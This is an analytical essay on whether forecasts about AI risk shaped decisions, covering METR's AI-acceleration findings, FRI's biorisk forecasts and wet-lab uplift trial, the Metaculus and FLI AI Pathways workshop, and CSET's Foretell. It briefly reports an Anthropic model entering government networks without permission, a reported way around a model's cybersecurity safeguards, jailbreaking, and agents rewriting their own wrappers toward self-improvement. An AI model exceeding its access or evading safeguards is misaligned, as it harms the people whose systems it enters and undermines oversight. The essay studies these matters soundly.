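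The two November documents can both be correct, because one assesses a single model and the other a trend. But thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 should have counted. He cites a point estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and a value of 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits. Anthropic could answer that overall pace includes growth in staff and computing power, but under its policy the test is only whether AI's share is plausibly substantial.

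The policy does not settle this kind of dispute, because it does not say how probable a doubling must be for Anthropic to "expect" it. If the 32 fits in 100 are read loosely as a 32% chance of a doubling, a company with a 10% threshold would already have acted, but one with a threshold above 50% would still be waiting.

Of these cases, the November determination comes closest to a forecast that changed a decision. Two filings eight days apart record different positions, and Anthropic said it based the determination on expectations. But METR published its findings on 5 November, between the two filings, so they may have prompted the change. A company also has legal reasons to be careful in a prospectus.

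Anthropic has not published the forecast. Its redactions to METR's work covered forecasts of how future models would score, and according to Zinner, the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

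It is also unclear whether the forecast was conditional on anything Anthropic could choose. To decide what to do next, the company would want to compare the acceleration it expects if it keeps using its newest models for research with what it expects if it restricts them. Under the new determination, the policy's plans apply, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, along with new steps on safety and security.

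## The 2025 forecast of AI-enabled epidemic risk

The forecast behind Anthropic's November determination is not public, but FRI has published forecasts on another danger that company thresholds cover, the use of AI to make biological weapons. In July 2025 it released what it called the largest study so far of expert views on the subject. FRI asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities, or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

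### The panel and its estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports in its summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, that 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one or the other. Most had a doctorate. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Some work on this risk professionally, which could have raised their forecasts. But FRI describes the superforecasters' answers as similar, so the experts' jobs probably explain little of the result.

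The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years if the risk stayed constant. FRI then described 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs) reached particular abilities. In one, a model matched the best team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Assuming this happened, the median forecast rose to 1.5%. Several other scenarios raised it by about as much.

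To study safeguards, FRI asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with company safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

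The company safeguards prevent jailbreaking, which is tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. Mandatory screening would require firms that make custom DNA to check their customers and what those customers order.

The 0.4% forecast also assumes that the most capable models have "closed weights", meaning that the developer keeps the parameters private and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can remove many safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download. FRI leaves the closed-weights condition out of its list of key findings, but it is demanding because it requires every leading developer to withhold its weights, which no single company can ensure.

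FRI's 95% confidence interval around each median estimates how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagreed. In a later FRI survey about nearly the same outcome, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

GovAI reached a comparable result with a different method. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to turn test results into risk estimates, drawing on historical cases, expert judgement and how often similar events have happened. In its scenario of substantial AI help for lone attackers, the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work. The result gives FRI's figures some support, but less than a fully independent estimate would, because it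 also relies on expert judgement and GovAI presents the FRI study among its own research.

### Comparing safeguards on one outcome

FRI had one group of forecasters estimate how each safeguard would change the same probability, so officials can compare safeguards by subtracting one answer from another. Officials often get a separate case for each safeguard instead, written by different people who measure harm in different ways. In the forecasts for the influenza scenario, AI raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, an increase of 0.95 percentage points. With the safeguards in place, the increase is 0.1 points, about nine tenths smaller.

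The safeguards cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, and an epidemic of this kind kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.0085 × 100,000). A regulator who values a life saved at $10m would put the benefit at $8.5bn a year or more, and could compare it with the cost of screening orders and securing models. This calculation again treats the median forecasts as if they came from one person.

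The calculation also holds only if AI has enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. If the chance of that by 2028 were 10%, and the safeguards had no benefit otherwise, the expected benefit would fall to 85 deaths prevented and $850m a year.

The 0.4% figure also covers the safeguards together, so a legislature that could only require screening could not use it to estimate the effect of screening alone. It may understate how much the safeguards help, because of a selection effect. Governments might make screening mandatory because somebody had attempted an attack, and forecasters who had this in mind would give a higher risk than if the safeguards had been adopted without such an attempt.

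Many of FRI's capability scenarios refer to tests that someone can run, which is a practical advantage. A minister who reads that risk would rise "if AI becomes very good at biology" cannot tell when this has happened, but a score on a named test is much easier to check.

### The virology test

Most participants did not expect AI to outperform the top team on the virology test until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025, a few months after the forecasters answered. FRI thought models had probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

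*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on matched questions. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the testers wrote that they had not expected to find that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier. Many of the forecasters were presumably unaware of this too, so part of their error was about what AI could already do, and not only about how fast it would improve.

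The Forecasting Research Institute worded the condition in two slightly different ways. The memo refers to results that models achieve in the first quarter of 2026. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which announced the study, refers to an evaluation that somebody performs in that quarter. o3 could pass the test in April 2025, and the best models could presumably still pass it a year later, so the condition holds on either wording.

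In principle, a conditional forecast is most useful once its condition has come true, because the conditional probability, here P(epidemic | AI passes the test), becomes the new baseline. On this reasoning, the experts' forecast for 2028 should now be 1.5%. TIME, which had early access to the findings, drew roughly this conclusion. Under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", it suggested that human-caused pandemics might be five times more likely than a year earlier.

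No expert in the study had forecast that. They had answered a hypothetical question whose condition they thought unlikely, and the formula for baselines shows how unlikely. Take a forecaster who gave both of the median answers, and let p be the chance that AI passes the test in time:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × P(epidemic | AI does not pass)

The last probability cannot be below zero, so p cannot be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%.

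Forecasters told to assume that AI will pass a hard virology test years earlier than expected may also infer that AI has become much better at everything else, including guiding beginners through laboratory work. This inference probably explains part of the rise in forecast risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, since a test score cannot itself cause an epidemic.

There were at least two possible explanations for o3 matching the virologists on the test. AI might be closer to giving dangerous practical help than the forecasters had believed, or the test might be a weaker sign of such help than they had assumed. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster would put the risk at 2.7% if the first explanation were right and 0.3% if the second were. If the forecaster thinks the two are equally likely, the forecast is 1.5%. If later evidence cuts the chance of the first explanation to 10%, the forecast drops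 to 0.54% (0.1 × 2.7% + 0.9 × 0.3%), although the model's test score has not changed. A policymaker relying on the conditional forecast would therefore need to know which explanation the forecasters had in mind.

### The laboratory trial

The outcome in 2028 will be very weak evidence of which forecasters were right. If no such epidemic occurs, a forecaster who said 0.3% will get a Brier score of 0.000009, and one who said 1.5% will get 0.000225. That difference is far too small to separate good forecasters from bad ones, so FRI needed a related question that would be answered sooner.

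In August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, asked FRI to collect predictions about a randomised trial it was running. The trial tested whether LLMs help novices do the kind of laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus, and it followed 153 participants for eight weeks. Active Site gave everyone the materials they needed but few instructions, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs from mid-2025. It had arranged for the biosecurity safeguards to be removed from some of those models.

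Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026. Of the novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had LLMs. That is about five people against four, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pooling results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs raised success by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that LLMs helped, but it cannot rule out that they more than doubled a novice's chances on a typical task.

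In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these results with the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

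Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the result comes from a single trial. Even the superforecasters expected LLMs to double the success rate.

These errors are in the opposite direction from those of the 2025 study, whose participants had expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, so a policymaker could not correct FRI's numbers by always adjusting them the same way. The forecasters, who may not have been the same people in the two surveys, seem to have underestimated how fast AI would learn to answer questions and overestimated how much good answers would help someone who had never worked in a laboratory.

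The survey also provides an indirect check on the 1.5%. Active Site approached FRI after FRI had announced that o3 matched the virologists. If people reacted to that news as the 2025 experts had said they would, the new panel's baseline should have been close to 1.5%. It was 0.3%, as before. The new panel's forecast also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, a slightly broader outcome that should have raised the figure if anything.

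Some of the new panel may not have heard about o3's score, or may have thought it unimportant. The two panels may also have differed in outlook. Forecasters are also likely to overstate how much a piece of news would change their forecast when a hypothetical question presents it by itself. An official should therefore be careful about replacing 0.3% with 1.5% because the condition has come true, though none of this shows that 0.3% is the right figure.

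Forecasts tied to practical laboratory success look more stable. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, and the median forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks. The 2025 experts gave almost the same forecast, 1.25%, assuming that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The conditions differ, but most of the later panel thought success in the trial was strongly correlated with being able to make such a virus. The later panel's forecast was 0.7% if the repeat found that LLMs raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

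The trial result changed opinions only a little. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the outcome. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The spread of opinion on what future trials would imply also narrowed. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing agreement, but participants had also seen each other's forecasts, and people can move towards a group's view without learning anything about epidemics.

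A small change is reasonable because the trial tested novices for eight weeks with models that are now old, and it could not show how much LLMs help people who already have laboratory skills. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly helps such people or mainly opens the field to beginners. They also report an Anthropic study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, so the evidence on novices was mixed even before the trial.

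The forecasters expect slow progress. Their median prediction for the group with LLMs was a 7% success rate if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. On these forecasts, the scenario in which half of non-experts succeed is very unlikely, as is the $8.5bn benefit that a regulator might have calculated from it. But forecasts in this field were off by at least five years on the virology test, and Parry and colleagues note that AI's test scores have outpaced most near-term forecasts. A regulator would therefore be unwise to wait until 2030 on the strength of the 11% forecast.

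### Tracing the uptake

The clearest effect of the 2025 forecast was on the researchers who produced it. In the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, they write that they tested LLMs against teams of virologists "given this finding", meaning the forecast that LLMs matching a top team would raise the risk to 1.5%. By their account, the forecast helped them choose which ability to measure. However, the evidence that it changed their decision is one phrase in an abstract, and they had commissioned the forecast themselves.

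The second survey is graded "commissioned" because Active Site requested it. Active Site wanted forecasters to state, before the trial's result was known, how each possible result would change their view of the risk. This is good practice because it stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result all along. The trial was already under way, though, and Parry and colleagues do not report that the forecasts affected how Active Site ran it.

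The work came closest to governments through the *International AI Safety Report*. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for the series, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides much of its secretariat. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, credits new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and FRI with helping the writers "to present more specific scenarios and forecasts". That is enough to grade FRI's work in general as "cited", but Bengio does not name the epidemic study in that passage.

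The chapter on biological and chemical risks contains none of the study's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues report there that o3 beat 94% of experts on virology troubleshooting. They say the main gap in the evidence is the difficulty of turning demonstrated abilities into estimates of risk, which is what FRI had asked its panel to do. They may have thought the opinions of 68 people too weak a basis for a number that governments would repeat, a sensible worry given how TIME read the same number. The independent writers, not the governments, decided what to include, and they make no policy recommendations. Even if they had printed the 1.5%, this would not show that anyone had weighed the forecast, only that it had reached officials.

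Several AI companies did strengthen their biological safeguards in 2025, the kind of decision the study was designed to inform. Bengio and colleagues summarise the reasons the companies gave:

- Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant thresholds.
- OpenAI called its treatment of GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent a "precautionary approach" in the absence of definitive evidence.
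- Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning under its own policy.

All three reasons concern what a model can do, not the probability of an epidemic. Anthropic also activated its safeguards before the forecast was published, so the forecast could have supported that decision only afterwards, unless FRI had shared it privately, and there is no public sign of this. TIME's article on the FRI study links to its earlier story about the new Claude model triggering the safeguards, and reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning about biological misuse in the preceding months.

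The 1.5% forecast is of little use to a company that acts when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, because its rule does not depend on the size of the risk. The 0.4% forecast should be more relevant, since the company has to show that its safeguards work. But that forecast assumes a law on DNA orders and closed weights throughout the industry, so Anthropic or OpenAI cannot use it to work out how much of the risk its own safeguards remove.

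## The Metaculus and Future of Life Institute workshop for US policymakers

Two years before FRI's epidemic study, a smaller group tried something similar for US AI policy as a whole. In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds AI safety research and lobbies for regulation, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 people took part, some of them forecasters with good records on Metaculus and the rest experts on AI or AI policy. They considered which policies would most reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 16 May 2023) reports the results and describes the project as support for US policymakers.

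Weeks before the workshop, FLI had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, which gathered more than 25,000 signatures in five weeks. FLI's advocacy probably affected which policies the workshop considered, though it needn't have affected the forecasts.

### From scenarios to questions

The organisers started by writing four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI became powerful, whether one system or many dominated, and how much companies and countries cooperated.

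- In *The Pause Perdures*, society has chosen to hold AI at roughly the level of GPT-4 or a little above, partly because of some minor disasters.
- In *Gatekeeper*, a multinational non-governmental organisation runs a single, arguably superintelligent system for the public good.
- In *Accelerando, Diminuendo*, people hand more and more decisions to competing AI systems and do well at first. By 2030 the human population is falling sharply and few people know it.
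- In *Crash on Takeoff*, a company secretly uses an AI system to speed up its own improvement in 2028, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Experts then named and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the top twenty or so, the organisers and experts listed government policies and agreements between companies that might make a difference, and wrote forecasting questions about them. For *Crash on Takeoff*, the development might be AI agents that improve themselves, the policy might be a limit on what those agents can do, and the question might be how much the limit would reduce the chance of self-improvement. Working in this order helps because every question starts from something a government could do.

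Most of the questions were about either P(policy | event), such as the chance of limits on computing power after an AI disaster, or P(danger | policy), where the policy could be a law or an agreement between companies. An official choosing between bills needs P(danger | policy). P(policy | event) is a forecast of what officials themselves will do, so it is more useful to a campaigner deciding when to have a bill ready.

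Small teams, each with at least one experienced forecaster, answered the questions. On average only five or six people forecast each question, and the published figures are medians. Aldred wrote that readers should treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more people or more thought could easily change them.

### Limits on self-improving agents

Programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had become popular that spring. Each was a "wrapper", ordinary software that gives a language model a goal, asks it for the next step, carries out that step and reports the result back. The workshop considered whether an agent built this way might achieve a form of recursive self-improvement by rewriting its own wrapper to work better, then using the improved version to rewrite the wrapper again.

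Most wrappers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A law could require developers to block API calls that might lead to self-improvement. The workshop also considered export controls on models, which would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model more powerful than a stated level.

| Assumption | Median forecast of self-improvement through wrappers |
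|---|---|
| No API restrictions | 90% |
| API restrictions | 67% |
| API restrictions or model export controls, but not both, or neither | 90% |
| Both | 60% |

It looks as though API restrictions do most of the work, cutting the risk by 23 points, and export controls add only 7 more. But the participants also put the chance of API restrictions by 2027 at 7%, and the chance of both policies at 5%. So they thought that if API restrictions came, export controls would come too about five times in seven. The 67% is therefore mostly a forecast about both policies together. If x is the forecast for API restrictions alone, then

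67% = (5/7) × 60% + (2/7) × x

and x is about 84.5%. On these figures, API restrictions alone would cut the risk by only 5 or 6 points. That makes sense, because someone whose API calls are blocked could download an open model instead. The table's third row fits as well, since the average over all the cases without both policies comes to 89.9%. These are medians from a handful of people, so the 84.5% is rough. Still, a legislator who read only the table could easily pass API restrictions alone and expect four times the benefit that the forecasts imply.

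Aldred suggests that raising the chance of API restrictions is potentially a high-impact intervention for anyone worried about self-improving agents. A campaign that raised the chance from 7% to 17% would cut the probability of self-improvement by 2.3 percentage points (0.10 × 23). The value of that reduction depends on how dangerous self-improvement through wrappers is, and Aldred gives no forecast of catastrophe if it happens.

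The participants gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and their forecasts imply a chance of about 88% that agents would improve their own wrappers. If both forecasts cover the same period, the chance of disaster given self-improvement is at most 2/88, or about 2.3%, even if every such disaster required self-improvement. The participants evidently thought that most self-improvement of this kind would not lead to such a disaster, which weakens the case for making it the main target of a law.

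The forecasts about hardware are harder to reconcile. Participants expected limits on computing power to increase the number of leading developers, because the richest companies could no longer pull ahead by buying more chips. They gave a 51% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront in 2030 without limits, and a 68% chance with them. Elsewhere, their median forecast for the number of organisations at the forefront of "transformative" AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) is four, with an upper quartile of seven. The two questions may refer to different dates, and different people may have answered them. But an official worried about a race between developers would want to know whether to plan for four competitors or for more than ten.

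### Policy after a disaster

Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" occurred first, and at 10% if it did not. They reasoned that a warning shot would win support for proposals that had seemed too extreme. Part of the 20-point gap is probably a selection effect, since rapid progress in AI would make both a catastrophe and limits more likely.

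A moderate catastrophe meant a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. This was a low bar, with no minimum for how many people were hurt or how much of the harm was AI's fault. Participants thought such a catastrophe was 80% likely by 2030.

Later events support the general idea better than the particular forecast. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the government cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that in October the White House required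 AI companies to report security incidents, after an Anthropic model had entered government networks without permission. AiSeek is a weak source, and its account leaves the penalties unclear. But if it is right, the US government responded to AI incidents twice within months, neither time by limiting computing power. Officials seem to have chosen measures that fitted the incident over the policies campaigners had discussed longest.

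### Scoring the forecasts

**Mandatory reporting.** Participants gave a 15% chance that the government would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. On 30 October 2023, less than six months after Aldred's report, President Biden signed an executive order requiring this. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, so Congress did not need to vote. At the end of January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies were about to start. No AI disaster had prompted the order, although the participants had expected little action without one. They may have been thinking mainly of Congress.

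President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025. If the forecast was about whether the government would introduce such a duty at any time before 2026, the outcome is yes and the Brier score is (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72. If it was about whether the duty would be in force at the start of 2026, the outcome is no and the score is 0.15² = 0.02. Aldred doesn't say which the participants meant.

*Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, a later market copied from Metaculus, avoided this problem. It asked whether the rules would still be in force on 31 December 2025 if Trump won the 2024 election. It specified what companies had to report and applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that computing power suits legal rules because regulators can estimate it before training and verify it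 afterwards. It suits forecasting questions for the same reasons.

**An open-source equal of GPT-4.** Participants gave this a 45% chance by 2027. It has happened by most reasonable measures, since Graylin and Rosenwasser put several Chinese open models at or near the frontier of AI in 2026, three years after GPT-4. The forecast's score is 0.30. Someone could object that the models aren't fully open source, because their developers publish the weights but not necessarily the training data or methods. The models also come from well-funded companies, and some participants may have taken the question's phrase "open source ecosystem" to mean volunteers.

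The result also affects the export control forecast. A US ban on open release cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its model. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic, and advertised access without borders. The forecasters who gave a 60% chance of self-improvement with both policies in place probably assumed that the strongest open models would be American, so anyone using that forecast today would need to raise it.

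Participants gave a 40% chance that both major candidates would "meaningfully" discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate. There were two debates, with a different Democratic candidate in each, and neither included a serious exchange about AI. Kamala Harris mentioned it briefly in September, in an answer about competing with China. The answer is therefore no, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. If Trump had also mentioned AI, people would have disagreed about whether the candidates had discussed it "meaningfully".

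**Limits on computing power.** The US government has not imposed limits on computing power. A public Metaculus question with 43 forecasters, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, resolved to "No" for the period before 2026. The workshop's two conditional forecasts were 10%, which scores 0.01, and 30%, which scores 0.09. Only one of them counts, depending on whether a moderate catastrophe happened by 2025. A minister's remark about a large fraud that used faked voices might meet that condition, if such a fraud is a "disaster".

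| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Introduced, then repealed | 0.72 or 0.02 |
| Open-source equal of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 debate | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| US limits on computing power by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after a moderate catastrophe | No | 0.01 or 0.09 |

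Using the 10% forecast for computing power, the group's average score is 0.30 if the repealed order counts and 0.12 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the group did either somewhat worse than that or about twice as well, depending on the meaning of "by 2026". Four questions are too few to judge a group of forecasters.

Aldred's broadest conclusion was that meaningful US policy action on AI was unlikely before 2027. This looks largely right for federal law. In June 2026 a member of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), so Congress was still considering a duty related to the one Biden had created by order. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation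 In The New Congress* (2026) reported that both parties had supported rules for the most advanced models in bills, but that the scope and timing of any law were uncertain. But Aldred defines "meaningful" as reducing existential risk by a non-trivial amount, which nobody can observe, so supporters and critics of the 2023 order could judge the conclusion differently.

The forecasts about dangers are in a worse position, because neither policy they assumed has come into force. The June 2026 order came closest. As Fortune (2026) reported, it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by shutting off the models for everyone. The order limited who could use a model and not what an agent could ask of it, so it was not the API restriction the workshop had in mind. It did not ban open release either. Digital Policy Alert dates its withdrawal to 30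 June, 18 days after it took effect. The Biden administration had also announced limits on exporting the weights of powerful models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the core of that policy within six months, according to *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?*

The remaining forecast, 90% for a world without restrictions, can't be scored without a definition of self-improvement. The forecast was easily right under a loose definition that counts an agent editing its own wrapper and then doing slightly better on a test. A strict definition would require improvements that keep building on each other without human help. Supporters of API restrictions were presumably worried about self-improvement in the strict sense, but the forecasters may have had the loose one in mind.

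### What became of the workshop

Aldred wrote that more AI Pathways workshops would follow, the next in June 2023, and hoped they would be "even more directly useful for policy decisions". There is no public sign that they took place. *christian's Quick takes* (2023), a running list of Metaculus announcements that continues into 2024, covers tournaments on influenza, nuclear risk and Chinese AI chips but no second workshop. The closest thing to a follow-up was Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston in October 2024 that Metaculus hosted with the research group Convergence Analysis and FLI helped fund. About 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters discussed the economic effects of AI under three scenarios, rather than which laws to pass.

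On 17 May 2023, the day after Aldred's report, Metaculus opened public questions on two of the workshop's topics, limiting foreign access to AI models through APIs and requiring licences to train large models. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) attracted 93 forecasters, and Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) attracted 43. For an official who wanted a forecast in 2025, these would have been a better source than the workshop, since they had more forecasters and people could update their answers. But they cover only whether a policy will happen, while the more valuable half of the workshop was about whether it would help.

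FLI itself was best placed to use the forecasts. It testified in Congress and took part in the Senate's AI hearings, so it could have presented them to legislators. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, helped to found FLI and started Metaculus at the same time, partly to find out what would happen "if we did X and Y". When Filan (2025) asked him in an interview how useful Metaculus had been to FLI, he answered "surprisingly little". He said that once a question is well defined, it hardly ever matters whether the answer is 70% or 80%. He thought the value came from working out what people need to know to make a decision and turning that into precise questions.

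Aguirre did think some differences between forecasts matter. He considered the difference between 1% and 10% huge, and thought people in AI safety would plan differently if Metaculus forecast artificial general intelligence for 2030 rather than 2035. By this standard, the workshop's forecasts of 10% and 30% for limits on computing power were far enough apart to be useful. But FLI learned from them only that a disaster would help its cause, which it could have guessed.

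Aguirre's account of FLI's policies doesn't suggest that the workshop changed them. He listed mandatory licences for the most advanced models, independent safety checks before release, a pause in developing artificial general intelligence, and no superintelligence without very strong guarantees of safety. He did not mention API restrictions or a ban on releasing powerful models openly, the policies the workshop had found most promising. FLI had already called for a pause before the workshop. A short interview can't rule out a smaller influence, especially as Aguirre was speaking about Metaculus in general and did not mention AI Pathways.

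If the workshop influenced the government, it most likely influenced the October 2023 order, which introduced mandatory reporting, a policy the workshop had considered only months before. But the forecasts gave officials little reason to choose it. Participants thought the policy unlikely and expected it to have little effect on the number of leading developers, and Aldred did not single it out as promising. Officials also had many other sources for the idea.

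The grade depends on whose decisions are being considered. For FLI, the forecasts count as "commissioned", because FLI helped to organise the workshop and makes its own decisions about grants and lobbying. For US policymakers, whom the forecasts were meant to help, they get no grade on the public evidence, because nobody in government is known to have asked for them and no official document is known to cite them. FLI staff may have mentioned them in private meetings.

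Metaculus had a much better result during the Covid-19 pandemic with the Virginia Department of Health, which was a partner in a forecasting tournament from the start. According to Metaculus' announcement, the department used the forecasts in its planning sessions and shared them with local health staff and the governor's office, and one of its officials, Justin Crow, publicly thanked the forecasters. This would count as "consulted" if the subject were AI. Virginia's planners faced the same kind of decision repeatedly and learned within weeks or months how accurate the forecasts were. No particular official was waiting for the AI Pathways forecasts, and most of the dates they referred to were years away.

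## Government forecasting programmes and official reports

Unlike the AI Pathways workshop, a programme that takes its questions from government has an intended reader from the start, so its forecasts should be easier to put to use. One series of such programmes in the United States passed through three organisations before it closed. Britain's civil service has run its own forecasting site since 2020.

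### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

The American programmes began with Foretell, a pilot by CSET, the Georgetown research centre that later published *Decoding Intentions*. Cultivate Labs, a company that builds forecasting websites, created and maintained the platform. By October 2020 about 1,000 people had registered, most of them graduate students.

Foretell was an attempt to answer questions too broad to forecast directly. Nobody can score a forecast that "US–China tensions will rise", because people will disagree about whether they have. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe how CSET broke such questions down:

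1. Staff wrote three scenarios for 2025. In *Domestic & Securitized*, tensions rise while the AI industry declines and depends more on defence money. In *Virtually Integrated*, tensions fall and the industry booms. In *Tense Economic-Security Balance*, both rise.
2. They listed trends that would come before each scenario, which they called predictors. More Defense Department spending on AI research was one.
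3. They chose measurable quantities for each predictor. For tensions these were trade, visas for highly skilled Chinese citizens, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.
4. The crowd forecast each quantity, and staff compared its answer with a projection of past data.

The result is a number called the trend departure:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

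For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505bn in 2021, which was $142bn below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the confidence interval, $156bn, gives a score of 0.9 in the direction of higher tension. The other three measures scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average for tensions was 0.6.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
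|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Defense Department AI research spending | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Commercial AI research spending | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | For | Against | Not used |
| Remote technology jobs | 5.2 | Against | For | Not used |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, and about as likely as each other. They declined to calculate a total for each scenario because choosing predictors and weights would add errors without adding insight. A simple average would have been misleading. It gives *Virtually Integrated* 0.9, *Tense Economic-Security Balance* 0.3 and *Domestic & Securitized* −0.9, so the scenario they thought least likely scores far higher than the others. This is because of the predictor on remote jobs, which had presumably jumped because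 of the pandemic. Without that predictor, the order matches their conclusion.

This analysis used baseline forecasts. The crowd forecast trade and job advertisements without assuming either scenario, and CSET's staff then marked each predictor as evidence for or against the scenarios. These marks stand in for pairs of conditional forecasts, but they don't show how much more likely a predictor is in one scenario than in the other. Suppose strong revenue at large technology companies had a 60% chance in *Tense Economic-Security Balance* and a 20% chance in *Domestic & Securitized*. An official who gave the two scenarios even odds and then saw strong revenue should raise the probability of the first to 75%. If the chance were 60% in both, the official should keep the odds even. Rising tensions are close to this second case because both scenarios include them.

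Page and colleagues hoped the method would help analysts find what they disagreed about, such as the effect of an export control on American chipmakers. Forecasting that effect requires two conditional forecasts, one with the control and one without. Their method, as described in 2020, has no step for collecting either.

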